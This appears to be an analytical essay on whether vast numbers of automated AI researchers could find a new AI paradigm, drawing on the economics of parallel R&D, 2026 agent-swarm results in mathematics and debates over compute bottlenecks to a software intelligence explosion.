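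But the prize also disappears, and in Kitcher's model the prize led people to pursue different approaches. A million copies that have the same evidence and work only to find the right answer are like the chemists who all choose the most promising approach. Their choices may be even more uniform because they share the same training.

A manager can fix this by assigning a different direction to each group of copies. Like Kitcher's imaginary ruler, an AI company has complete control of its workforce, but it lacks the ruler's "unerring eye" for the merits of each theory.

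The company may not want a wide search either. If managers rate projects by how much they improve the next model, they will choose a likely gain of 1% over a long shot, and the copies will work on what the managers choose. Training could have a similar effect if it rewards copies for raising a score within hours. The economist Scherer (2011) noted in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* that society usually gains more from an innovation than the innovator does, so companies pursue fewer parallel approaches than would be best for everyone, although competition to be first may reduce the gap.

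### The arithmetic of long shots

Suppose a company pursues N directions, each with an independent chance p of success. All of them fail with probability (1 − p)^N, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^N

If p is 1 in 10,000, the chances are as follows:

| Directions tested | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 10% |
| 10,000 | 63% |
| 30,000 | 95% |

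If each direction independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, testing 10,000 of them produces one success on average, but some searches will have two or more and 37% will have none. These figures assume that all the directions are different, so copies of an automated researcher will cover fewer directions than their number suggests if their ideas overlap.

Each test costs money. With a budget B and a cost c per test, the company can test at most B/c directions. When p is small, the chance of success is then about

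1 − e^(−pB/c)

For a given budget, the chance of at least one success depends on p/c, the chance of success per dollar. A budget of $100 million pays for 10,000 tests at $10,000 each and gives a 63% chance. At $1 million per test, it pays for 100 tests and gives a 1% chance. A company with enough money for 100 tests can test only 100 directions, even if it has a million automated researchers.

Cheap copies of an automated researcher help if researchers' time is a large part of the cost. Suppose testing a direction takes $500,000 of researchers' time and $50,000 of computing power. If the researchers' time became free, a company could test eleven times as many directions on the same budget. If the costs were reversed, it could test only 10% more. Helm-Burger's case for wide search was about the first kind of direction, where an unfamiliar idea takes a lot of work but only small experiments.

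The formula also shows when to stop. If one success is enough, an extra direction matters only if all the others fail. With V as the value of a success, adding another direction to N others is worthwhile as long as

p × V × (1 − p)^N > c

Suppose a success is worth $1 billion, each direction has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, and a test costs $10,000. The company should then test about 23,000 directions for $230 million, which gives a 90% chance of at least one success. If a test costs more than $100,000, even the first one loses money on average. A new paradigm might be worth far more than $1 billion, which would justify a wider search or more expensive tests.

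Assuming that every direction has the same chance of success overstates the value of a wide search. A sensible company tests the most promising directions first, so the later ones are less likely to work. Suppose the best direction has a 1 in 100 chance, the second-best has half that chance, the third-best has a third of the best one's chance, and so on. Testing 100 directions then gives a 5% chance of success, and testing 10,000 gives only 9%. A very wide search is therefore most useful when people are bad at ranking directions, because a good ranking puts most of the successes near the top of the list.

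### Parallel attempts or an early choice

The economist Richard Nelson studied a similar problem for the US Air Force at the RAND Corporation, a research institute. Nelson (1959), in *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, concluded that the case for parallel projects is clearest when three conditions hold:

- the Air Force wants a large technical advance
- it is very unsure which design is best
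- prototypes are cheap compared with the finished system

Scherer retells an example from a 1961 article by Nelson, in which the Air Force wants a new fighter aircraft. A prototype costs $10 million, takes 20 months, and shows whether a design is good or bad. A design has a 40% chance of being good, and a good one needs another $50 million and 20 months. A bad one can still be made to work, but needs another $100 million and 50 months.

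With one prototype, the expected cost in millions of dollars is 10 + 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 100 = 90. With two prototypes, the chance that at least one design is good rises to 1 − 0.6² = 64%, and the expected cost is 20 + 0.64 × 50 + 0.36 × 100 = 88. The second prototype costs $10 million but cuts the expected development cost by $12 million, because the Air Force is less likely to end up developing a bad design.

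| Plan | Expected cost | Expected time |
|---|---|---|
| One prototype | $90 million | 58 months |
| Two at once | $88 million | 51 months |
| Three at once | $91 million | 46 months |
| Up to three, one after another | $80 million | 66 months |

Scherer added the last plan in the table, which Nelson did not consider. In this plan, the Air Force builds one prototype and starts another only if the design turns out to be bad. This is the cheapest plan but also the slowest. So parallel attempts mainly save time, and they are worth paying for when delay is expensive. If each month of delay costs $1 million, as Nelson assumed, building three prototypes at once is the best of the parallel plans.

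Mixing the two approaches often works better than either alone. In one of Scherer's calculations, each test costs $1,000 and has a 1% chance of a success worth $25,000 a year. If all the tests have to run at once, the most profitable number is 108, with a 66% chance of success. If the company can split the tests into two rounds and skip the second after an early success, the most profitable plan has up to 174 tests. The chance of success rises to 83% and the profit is substantially higher, but the work takes about five months longer on average. Three or four rounds add little more.

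Like prototypes, an AI company's small training runs cost little compared with training a full-size model. But Nelson's prototypes always showed correctly whether a design was good. Small runs may not, and parallel attempts are worth less if the company still can't tell which one to develop.

### Why rare, huge payoffs favour breadth

Some successful directions are worth much more than others. Scherer reports that in the samples he and a colleague studied, the most profitable tenth of innovations earned between 48% and 93% of all profits. Statisticians call such payoffs heavy-tailed, because extremely large values are rare but not negligible.

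Scherer illustrated this with an imaginary dartboard of 100 payoffs. Each payoff was $1,000 × 10^z, where z is a random number from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Over 40 boards, payoffs averaged about $7,000, while the best payoff on each board averaged about $335,000. When a throw cost $4,000 or less, the most profitable choice was to throw at least 100 darts, even though many hit payoffs worth less than the throw.

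When only the best result counts, the same formula gives a wider search a large advantage. The best of 100 payoffs is typically around $290,000, and the best of 10,000 is around $6.5 million, or 22 times as much. The gain is much smaller if payoffs follow an ordinary bell curve. With an average of $100 and a standard deviation of $15, going from 100 payoffs to 10,000 raises the best one from about $137 to about $157.

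A paradigm jump would be an extreme payoff of the first kind, so the average result of a long shot is a poor guide to whether to try many of them. However, nobody knows how heavy the tail of payoffs is for neglected directions in AI. Scherer's evidence comes from profits on innovations, and a commercial blockbuster isn't necessarily a big scientific advance. He also assumed that the payoffs are independent, and warned that an organisation which keeps favouring the same broad approaches will get the same payoffs repeatedly and earn less.

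### A test with AI research agents

Researchers at Google and the University of Wisconsin–Madison have applied similar reasoning to automated research. Their system, the Agentic Idea Manager (Choi, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, *AIM*, 2026), groups research ideas into clusters and ranks them using the results so far. It assigns some copies to test the favourites and others to test ideas that look less promising or on which it has little data. Another part of the system checks whether the finished code implements the idea, so that an idea isn't judged on the results of something else.

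Their theoretical result concerns K different directions, of which G are nearly as good as the best. To find at least one of the good ones with probability 1 − δ, it is enough to test

C ≥ (K/G) × ln(1/δ)

different directions. If one direction in 20 is good, 14 tests give a 50% chance, 46 give 90% and 60 give 95%. If one in 10,000 is good, a 95% chance takes about 30,000 tests, the same as in the table above. This is no coincidence, since G/K is the chance that a randomly chosen direction is good. Choi and colleagues also assume that nobody can tell good directions from bad ones before testing them. Under that assumption, covering more directions matters most when good ones are rare.

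They compared AIM with other research agents on ten tasks, such as speeding up a transformer's attention calculation and training a small model to predict video. All the agents used the same language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each could run at most 300 experiments on the five tasks about making software faster, and 60 on the five that involved training models or writing code for GPUs. AIM scored 67.0% on the first group, against 65.4% for the best rival, ScientistOne. On the second group it scored 55.8% against 50.9%. It also reached ScientistOne's best score on the attention task up to 3.1 times faster.

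The gains are fairly small, and only part of them can come from searching more widely. On the attention task, AIM scored 90.5%. It scored 85.9% without grouping and ranking ideas, and 89.2% without explicitly choosing between exploring and backing favourites. So grouping and ranking seems to have mattered more than deliberate exploration. In one round of another task, though, a favourite scored 0.119, while an idea that AIM had ranked fifth out of six in its cluster scored 0.377, equal to the best result so far.

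That task was to choose training data that would make a language model better at following instructions. AIM scored 61.8%, far below the 82.7% scored by AdaEvolve, an agent that keeps improving its best program. Choi and colleagues suspect that success depended on tuning one recipe, so there was little to gain from trying different ones.

These tasks are also very different from a search for long shots. The fixed-schedule version of AIM tested five ideas in each of five rounds. By its designers' formula, 25 tests are enough for a 95% chance of success only if at least one direction in eight is good.

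## What has parallel search by AI agents achieved in mathematics?

AI agents have had much bigger successes in mathematics than on the software and training tasks that AIM attempted. Between August and November 2026, they proved results that mathematicians had sought for decades, and one proof took thousands of agents. These proofs are the strongest evidence so far that large numbers of copies can find important things people have missed.

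In each case, a computer checked at least some of the work using Lean, a programming language for proofs. A Lean proof spells out every step, and a small program confirms that each one follows from the steps before it.

| Result | Agents | Search time | Tokens or cost | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros of the zeta function, August | About 60, after some 1,000 in a failed first session | A day and a half | 31 million tokens | Lean and outside experts |
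| Navier–Stokes, September | About 10,000 | 88 hours | 130 billion tokens, millions of dollars | Lean |
| 372 problems, October | Mostly one per problem | About 3 hours of ChatGPT Pro computing per result | Roughly $100 to $1,000 per result | Lean for 42% |
| Riemann hypothesis, November | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Lean, with several checking programs |

### The zeros of the zeta function

How the prime numbers are spread out depends on the points where the Riemann zeta function equals zero. In 1859, Bernhard Riemann conjectured that all the zeros that matter lie on a single line. Mathematicians had proved this for at least 41.6% of them. An unreleased version of Claude raised the figure to 67.2%, according to Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026).

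Jarred Sumner, an Anthropic employee who is not a mathematician, had asked Claude to attempt the whole hypothesis. In a first session, Claude tried 650 ideas and none worked. Anthropic's log of the project, *How the two-thirds argument was found*, says that session used roughly a thousand short-lived agents and left a list of 106 surviving ideas. Another instance of Claude, the coordinator, reviewed the list and found that every idea was a known theorem, a restatement of the hypothesis, a numerical check or close to a tautology, and the final proof used none of them.

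In the second session, the coordinator launched sixty subagents and gave each one only a written brief and the files listed in it. Two produced the central ideas. Thirty tried approaches that failed or went unused, thirteen acted as referees, and the rest did supporting or unrelated work.

The successful approach came from a failed attempt to prove the hypothesis outright. The coordinator had asked one subagent to build a mathematical object that would do this, and had called the task a "moonshot" in advance. The subagent couldn't build the object, and found that this was because something like a matrix, which should have had only positive eigenvalues (numbers that describe how a matrix stretches space), also had negative ones. Twelve hours later, the coordinator suggested that if each pair of zeros off the line produced one negative eigenvalue, counting the negative eigenvalues would limit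 the number of such pairs.

It gave this plan to a new subagent, E2, whose annotated transcript is Anthropic's *How the one-half result was found* (2026). Within fifty minutes, E2 had concluded that the plan was empty, because the correct count of negative eigenvalues was zero in every range it could compute. An hour and a half later, it had turned the method around and was counting positive eigenvalues instead. In outline, the primes guarantee that there are at least three quarters as many positive eigenvalues as zeros. A zero on the line can account for one positive eigenvalue, but a pair of zeros off the line accounts for only one between them. If x is the share of zeros on the line, then

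x + (1 − x)/2 ≥ 3/4

and so x is at least 1/2. Another subagent found a stronger inequality in about three hours, which raised the share to two thirds, and further tuning took it slightly higher.

Claude then wrote a Lean version with the help of an Anthropic employee. Two Anthropic mathematicians studied the argument, and two outside experts examined the paper. Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) report in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* that a later proof reached the same bounds by a different method.

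This history gives little evidence that a wide search is enough on its own, since a thousand short-lived agents contributed only a list of things not to repeat. The proof depended on three subagents that built on one another's results. But the coordinator launched the first of the three as part of a wide search and expected it to fail. If the coordinator had tried only the approaches most likely to succeed, it might never have launched that subagent.

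### The Navier–Stokes equations

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. For about ninety years, nobody knew whether a smooth flow could develop a singularity, where the fluid's speed grows without limit in a finite time. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this question one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reported a proof that a singularity can form when a smooth outside force pushes the fluid, a case the official problem allows.

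OpenAI first set agents to work on all the open Millennium problems and a few easier ones. For Navier–Stokes, some groups of agents tried to prove that flows always stay smooth, and others tried to prove the opposite. Meanwhile, nearly a hundred agents took about fifty hours to find a singularity in the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity. OpenAI's staff thought this meant Navier–Stokes was within reach, so they moved agents from the other Millennium problems to it and gave them the Euler result. They encouraged the groups to try different approaches and later shared the most useful findings among them. They also switched to a better-trained version of the model partway through.

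The winning group of about 10,000 agents found the proof 88 hours after the first agents started. The agents had sent one another 2.7 million messages. Another model, GPT-6 Astra, then took 17 hours to write and check the proof in Lean. According to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars". Gusev and Bernal Neira cite an outside estimate that a customer would have paid several million to ten million dollars at list prices. At the same price per token, the zeta result would have cost one or two thousand dollars.

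The agents got this direction from human mathematicians. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* traces it to Luis Martínez-Zoroa's 2021 doctoral thesis and his later work with Diego Córdoba. While most specialists were using computer simulations to look for singularities, Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa stacked infinitely many well-behaved flows so that the combination broke down. Their method relied on the outside force, a term that most experts left out of the equations because they thought it made no difference, as Scientific American explained. But the force they needed was not smooth, and the agents' contribution was to make it smooth.

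Two people had already opened up a neglected direction, and the agents finished the work. It is hard to tell whether this took 10,000 agents, since OpenAI reported no comparable attempt with fewer. The mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had been working on the same approach with Claude and OpenAI's Codex. In August they obtained a singularity for the Euler equations with a smooth force. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that in November they announced a stronger Navier–Stokes result than OpenAI's. The agents were fast, but a small team using AI tools got at least as far within a few months.

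### One agent per problem

OpenAI also gave the same model about 4,000 open problems, and on 6 October it published 722 manuscripts with solutions to or progress on 372 of the problems. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI maths release* that nearly every manuscript came from a single prompt to a single agent.

The model therefore solved or advanced about 9% of the problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) notes that OpenAI describes 63% of the 372 problems as fully solved and reports special cases for another 27%. The paper very roughly estimates the cost at $100 to $1,000 per result. If failed attempts cost about as much as successful ones, the whole project cost between $400,000 and $4 million, or about $1,000 to $11,000 for each problem solved or advanced. OpenAI soon withdrew three of the proofs and repaired fourteen others.

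An earlier OpenAI model had already solved ten research problems at similar prices in August, using about $2,000 worth of tokens in total, according to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*.

The cost may have been low because some of the problems were easier than people thought. The MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland told Scientific American that experts and students may spend less time on a problem once it has a reputation for being hard. The case for long shots depends on this kind of neglect, and here cheap agents took advantage of it.

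Leech and colleagues count only 78 counterexamples among the 372 results, or 21%. The results would be less impressive if most were counterexamples, because an agent needs only one exception to refute a general claim and might find it by testing many candidates, while a general proof has to cover every case. djbinder's *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, a December 2026 post on LessWrong, found a similar share in a wider count. Among the 300 open problems that papers mention most, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the previous decade. The post also found that 32 of the 100 most-mentioned problems had been resolved in six months, when the previous record for a whole year was four.

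The October release also included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question in theoretical computer science. It concerns puzzles in which every constraint links two variables, and the value of one determines the value of the other. The conjecture is that it is NP-hard to distinguish puzzles in which nearly all the constraints can be satisfied at once from puzzles in which hardly any can. A fast method for an NP-hard problem would also solve thousands of others that computer scientists believe have no fast solution. A fast method from the 1990s can divide any network into two parts so that the number of links between them is at least 87.8% of the maximum, and the proof implies that guaranteeing even slightly more is NP-hard.

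Scott Aaronson's October 2026 post *The Mathocalypse* reported that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the Unique Games Conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction. The proof was not one of the two exceptions OpenAI listed to its standard procedure, so a single agent seems to have come up with one of the most original ideas in the release.

### The Riemann hypothesis

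On 20 November, Alpöge announced a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis, found with Claude. He released it as 17 million lines of Lean, without a conventional paper. Independent mathematicians ran several checking programs on it, and the next day the Lean community announced its "full confidence" in the proof, as quoted in Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026).

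Much less is public about the search. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) summarises Alpöge's own account: he guided the work from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might fit together, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. That sounds more like a long collaboration on one line of reasoning than a search across many. The proof shows how capable the model is, but we can't learn much from it about parallel search without knowing the number of agents or failed attempts.

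### Many problems, many approaches or one long argument

The October release is the clearest success for parallel search. Different agents simply worked on different problems. At a 9% success rate, 31 attempts at randomly chosen problems from the list would have about a 95% chance of producing at least one result. The most valuable results were much rarer. Leech and colleagues rate at least three as worthy of a Fields Medal, the most famous prize in mathematics, which is about one for every 1,300 problems attempted. One notable result, which rules out zeros of the zeta function in part of the region where they might have been, was an exception to the three-hour procedure and probably took far more computing.

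There is less evidence that trying many approaches to the same problem helps. In the Navier–Stokes search, it made sense to work on both possible answers because nobody knew which was right. OpenAI could also move thousands of agents as soon as the Euler result came in, much as Kitcher's laboratory head could move a team. But the 130 billion tokens used on Navier–Stokes would have been enough for at least 6,500 attempts of the October kind, based on Leech and colleagues' upper estimate of 20 million tokens per result. Whether the swarm was the better use of those tokens depends on whether one Millennium problem is worth more than several hundred lesser ones.

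Every success also required at least one agent to reason well for a long time. E2 worked alone for three and a half hours. The subagent that improved its result thought for 91 minutes without writing anything before it found the key inequality. If the Unique Games proof came from a single agent, breadth explains why an agent was working on the problem, but not how it found the new construction. A company looking for a new AI paradigm might do best to copy this approach and have a capable agent work at length on each of many directions.

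### Why mathematics suits this kind of search

A wide search produces many wrong answers, so it is useful only if someone can easily find the right ones. Lean makes this possible in mathematics. A human still has to confirm that the theorem in the Lean file is the intended one, but that can be quick. For OpenAI's result on the zeros of the zeta function, the statement is nine lines long, while the paper is 199 pages.

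Writing proofs in Lean used to be slow work for experts, but it has become much faster. A team of Claude agents took eleven days to write a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which was first proved in the 1990s, and by November Anthropic could do the same in 30 hours, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*. Mathematicians can also now confirm that a proof is correct well before they understand it. They knew within a day that the proof of the Riemann hypothesis was correct, but expected to spend months working out why the argument succeeds.

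Proofs also need no experiments, so nearly all the cost of an attempt is the cost of running the agent, and the two fall almost in proportion. Even if only one problem in 10,000 were solvable, a company that tried 30,000 problems would have a 95% chance of solving at least one. At October's prices, that would cost between $3 million and $30 million.

AI research lacks both advantages. Nobody can state in nine lines what a new paradigm has to achieve and have a computer confirm that a proposal achieves it. Researchers have to train systems to find out, and a small system that works well may perform worse than expected when they make it larger. Ruthenis worried that automated researchers without taste would pass bad ideas along to busy senior people. Lean removes much of that problem in mathematics because it rejects false proofs, however persuasive they look. Outside mathematics, the problem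 can return quickly. Gusev and Bernal Neira's agents, working mostly on optimisation and physical science, produced in weeks what the two researchers estimated would take them months to review.

Even in mathematics, Lean only checks finished arguments. The coordinator could not have used it to tell that an obstruction from a failed attempt would be useful twelve hours later. That took judgement, and the agents showed some. When E2 returned its result, the coordinator's first reaction was "my prior is that it's wrong", and it sent the proof to three referees who could not see one another's reports.

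### Is a new proof technique like a new paradigm?

Much of this work combined existing methods. Claude's zeta result joined a recent series of papers to a method from 2000. Leech and colleagues see little originality in OpenAI's result about the zeta function's zeros, which mainly makes two earlier methods work together. These advances are important, but they resemble a refinement in AI more than a jump to a new paradigm. The same is true of the agents' contribution to the Navier–Stokes proof. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa made the bigger change of approach in that field, and the agents came later, like the researchers who made diffusion models work in 2020.

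The Unique Games proof is the best evidence that agents can do more than recombine existing ideas. A new construction can change a field if other people use it on other problems, as happened with the transformer in deep learning. But the agents were still proving a statement that people had written down in advance, by standards that everyone already accepted. A new AI paradigm would probably also require choosing a different problem, such as how to learn from far less data, and deciding which early results count as progress.

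The Riemann hypothesis may turn out to be a stronger case. In March 2026, the mathematician Terence Tao said that people prize the problem partly because a proof seemed to require a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. Williams reports that the proof is still too long and rough for anyone to say whether it contains ideas useful elsewhere.

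## How much computing power would be left to test each direction?

A search for a new way to build AI, unlike a search for proofs, needs experiments, and these must share a limited supply of chips.

### Splitting 10^26 operations

Suppose a company sets aside 10^26 arithmetic operations for testing long shots. If an H100 chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, 100,000 of these chips would take about a month to do the work. At $2 an hour per chip, the month would cost about $140 million.

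Divided among a million directions, that leaves 10^20 operations for each. A common rule of thumb for training a language model is

operations = 6 × parameters × tokens

where the parameters are the network's adjustable weights. Another rule is to use about 20 tokens of text per parameter. Together they give 120 × parameters² = 10^20, so each direction could train one model with about 0.9 billion parameters on 18 billion tokens. A single H100 could do this in three days for about $140.

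| Directions | Operations for each | Parameters | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 10^20 | 0.9 billion | 18 billion |
| 10,000 | 10^22 | 9 billion | 180 billion |
| 100 | 10^24 | 91 billion | 1.8 trillion |
| 1 | 10^26 | 913 billion | 18 trillion |

Each direction needs many experiments, so the copies would have to divide the 10^20 operations further. Ten equal runs would allow models of about 0.3 billion parameters, which is small but enough for some real research. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) used runs of at most this size to compare model designs and text collections from 2019 to 2025. They found that better data had cut the computing power needed for a given performance by a factor of 12, and better model designs by a factor of 3.7.

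Some past breakthroughs would also have fitted into the budget of 10^20 operations per direction. Training AlexNet took about 1/200 of that, and training the larger of the two original transformers took about a quarter. Training a diffusion model for tiny photographs took roughly a tenth, assuming that its chips ran at 30% of their top speed. The earlier diffusion example allowed for fifty such runs, which would need almost 6 × 10^20 operations. At that rate, the company could test about 175,000 directions instead of a million, which is still a very wide search.

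The budget could be much larger. The company in Kokotajlo and Lifland's forecast has 10 million H100s, which would perform 10^26 operations in about seven hours. If it used a quarter of its chips for long shots for a year, a million directions would get about 3 × 10^22 operations each, enough to train a model with 16 billion parameters. But if Alexander is right, companies are unlikely to use that much computing power on long shots.

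### The copies need chips too

Suppose each copy produces 50 tokens a second and each token takes 2 × 10^11 operations, which is about right for a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token. A million copies then perform

1,000,000 × 50 × 2 × 10^11 = 10^19 operations a second

and get through 10^26 in about 116 days. By then each copy has produced 500 million tokens and used as much computing power on thinking as its direction has for experiments. If both had to come out of the same 10^26 operations, and the company split them equally, the copies could work for only 58 days and each direction would get half as much for experiments.

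At the speed assumed for training, a million copies would occupy 25,000 H100s. The real number would probably be several times higher, because chips usually generate text less efficiently than they train models. That would be a large share of the chips at a company with 100,000 of them, but a very small share at one with 10 million.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a 2026 paper, treats computing power for experiments, for running AI workers and for training as separate inputs, each of which can limit progress. Companies can move chips between these uses. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) describes an illustrative company that gives 64% of its computing power to research on making AI more capable and 19% to serving customers. Larsen and Dean want to slow AI progress by capping the research share, and roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027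 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year.

### How much can extra researchers do with the same chips?

Economists often describe research with a constant-elasticity production function:

Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here Y is the pace of progress, K is computing power for experiments and L is research labour, human or artificial. The weight α sets how much computing power matters relative to labour, and ρ sets how well one can replace the other. If ρ is above zero, plenty of one makes up for a shortage of the other, but if it is below zero, the scarcer input eventually limits progress.

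Measure everything relative to today, so that K, L and Y all start at 1, and give the two inputs equal weights. Now keep K at 1 and let L grow without limit. If ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks towards zero, and the labour term disappears. What remains is the ceiling:

Y = 0.5^(1/ρ)

At ρ = −0.2, the limit is 0.5^(−5) = 2^5 = 32, so progress can be at most 32 times as fast as today, however many researchers the company adds.

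| ρ | Pace with 10 times the labour | Pace with 900 times the labour | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 2.4 | 4.8 | about 6 |
| −0.2 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 3.0 | 17 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 3.2 | 30 | none |

The value of ρ makes an enormous difference only once labour has grown a lot, so measurements at companies with slightly more labour than usual will be of little use for predicting what a million copies could do. The ceiling also depends heavily on the weights. If computing power has a weight of two thirds instead of one half, the ceiling at ρ = −0.2 falls from 32 to less than 8.

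Suppose people would test 1,000 long shots a year, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of success. They would have a 10% chance of at least one success that year. Doubling the pace would raise this to 18%, a sixfold increase to 45%, and a 32-fold increase to 96%. So even a fairly low ceiling on the pace would allow a useful search, though perhaps not a decisive one.

### Epoch AI's objection

The research group Epoch AI used this kind of model to argue against a software-only intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI software faster and faster without more chips. Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* argues that if ideas and experiments are complements, the acceleration can last only until the company runs short of computing power.

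Epoch AI acknowledged that nobody had a good estimate of ρ for AI research, so it borrowed one from US manufacturing. A 2014 study by Oberfield and Raval put the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital, σ, at 0.7. This elasticity measures how strongly firms switch from one input to the other when relative prices change. Since σ = 1/(1 − ρ), a σ of 0.7 gives a ρ of about −0.4 and a ceiling of about six. Ideas also get harder to find, so progress would then slow down again unless the company got more chips.

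Part of Tom Davidson's reply, in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), concerns the borrowed estimate of ρ. Economists usually estimate ρ where the ratio of labour to capital varies by a factor of about two, while automation could change that ratio by a factor of thousands. Estimates over longer periods also tend to show weaker bottlenecks, perhaps because firms reorganise to use whatever they have plenty of. Fast AI workers might reorganise in days or weeks.

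Davidson also finds the implied limits on the speed-up hard to believe. With ρ at −0.4, trillions of superintelligent researchers could speed up progress only about sixfold. Davidson considers a limit below tenfold implausible and one below 30-fold somewhat implausible, and concludes that ρ most likely lies between −0.2 and 0.

The doubts about manufacturing data seem right. But Davidson's own range is based largely on intuition about what abundant researchers could do, such as optimising every part of the system and stopping bad experiments early, and much of that is refinement. The ceiling could be higher for refinements than for paradigm jumps, or lower, but neither Epoch AI nor Davidson estimates the two separately.

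### Could they run smaller experiments?

One of Davidson's replies is that researchers could run smaller experiments and extrapolate from the results. This matters because, with the budget above, the company could test a million directions if $140 of computing power were enough for each. If each direction had a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, about a hundred would work.

But each direction might need a training run that uses about as much computation as a human brain does in a lifetime. A commenter on Byrnes's essay estimated that such a run would cost $200,000. If so, the same $140 million would pay for 700 directions, and the chance of at least one success would be 7%.

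The transformer and diffusion models both worked at small scale, which supports Davidson. But these examples are somewhat biased, because researchers with little computing power could only have discovered ideas that work at small scale. Nobody knows how many good ideas they missed. A new approach today also has to look promising next to language models that people have spent years refining.

Some methods help mainly in large models. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an invented example of a method that saves only 10% at 10^20 operations but makes training four times as efficient at 10^25. Davidson thinks such methods only slightly weaken the case for an intelligence explosion, because companies probably measure progress every few months, and their training runs do not grow much in that time. This reasoning applies less to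 a long shot, which might go from a 10^20-operation test to a full-size model in one step. How well small tests predict large-scale results is a matter of both validation and computing power.

### Would more efficient algorithms help?

Davidson argues that researchers need experiments rather than computing power as such. When algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on systems of a given ability. So the number of experiments can grow along with the number of researchers, even if the company buys no more chips.

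Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates that the efficiency of language models doubles about every six months. At that rate, 10^20 operations would achieve after a year what took 4 × 10^20 at the start.

Efficiency gains help refinement more than a paradigm jump. An optimiser tuned for transformers may be useless for a system that learns very differently. Better data is more likely to carry over, and Patel and Han's results suggest that data accounts for most of the gains, at least in small models. But efficiency gains also improve the existing methods that a new paradigm has to outperform. If today's approach becomes four times as efficient while a neglected one doesn't improve, the neglected one looks worse in every comparison.

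A new paradigm might not improve at the same rate, either. As a rough guide to how fast very different kinds of AI might improve, Forethought looked at algorithms in general. Over several decades, close to half of algorithm families hardly improved on large problems. About a quarter doubled in efficiency every one to three years, and another quarter doubled more than once a year.

A sceptic could answer that only near-frontier experiments count, those close in size to the largest training runs, and that more efficient algorithms don't allow more of them because companies also use the computing power this frees up to train more capable models. Davidson replies that over the past ten years the largest runs grew faster than the supply of chips, so the world could run fewer and fewer near-frontier experiments, yet algorithms kept improving.

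That is good evidence about refinement but weaker evidence about jumps, because no change as big as the transformer has arrived since 2017. The shortage of large experiments may be part of the reason, or, as Alexander suggests, companies may not have looked very hard.

### Would smarter workers need fewer experiments?

The manufacturing estimates cover the effect of adding workers, but not the effect of making workers much smarter or faster at thinking, both of which help research. Davidson cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if everyone at their company were as good as its best researcher instead of its median one. Their median guess was six times faster.

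This may be Davidson's best reply about paradigm jumps. Researchers who choose directions twice as likely to work achieve as much as researchers with twice the computing power. If they also design experiments that need half as much computing power to show whether a direction works, they achieve as much as researchers with four times the computing power.

But the survey was about progress in general, and people who are excellent at improving transformers may not be especially good at judging what could replace them. The reply also departs from the original claim, which was about the number of researchers. If better judgement is what overcomes the shortage of chips, a company should prefer a thousand excellent automated researchers to a million ordinary ones.

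### Are there routes that need little computing power?

In the production function, the scarcest input can hold up research. Davidson suggests that research may instead have several possible routes to progress, any one of which could be enough. Researchers might extrapolate from tiny experiments, design much better experiments, collect data from the systems they already run, or improve scaffolding (the software and tools around a finished model).

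Most of these routes lead to better versions of current systems. Scaffolding, for example, makes a language model more useful without changing how people train it.

Theory is a more promising route to a paradigm jump, since the proofs of 2026 took a lot of thinking and no experiments. Agents might prove that some learning method needs far less data than present ones, which would make it worth testing, or that a whole family of methods cannot work, which would make many tests unnecessary. However, deep learning worked long before anyone could explain why very well, so a search guided by theory might have missed it.

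Davidson also mentions a thought experiment, tentatively credited to Greenblatt, in which unlimited AI workers replace experiments entirely by doing a neural network's arithmetic in their heads. Davidson grants that this is impractical. If each token takes 2 × 10^11 operations, a worker that needed only one token per multiplication would use hundreds of billions of times as much computing power as running the network.

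After these replies, Davidson still gave only a 10–40% chance that software alone would deliver a 100,000-fold gain in effective training compute within a year. Effective training compute counts better algorithms as if they were extra chips. Davidson was not sure how much this estimate differed from Epoch AI's view.

### What researchers at AI companies expected

Five researchers from leading AI companies discussed a similar scenario in Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025). In the scenario, 30 digital copies with the same skills replace each employee, and each copy thinks 30 times as fast, so the company has 900 times as much research labour. The researchers thought progress might become 2 to 20 times as fast, but stressed that they were very unsure.

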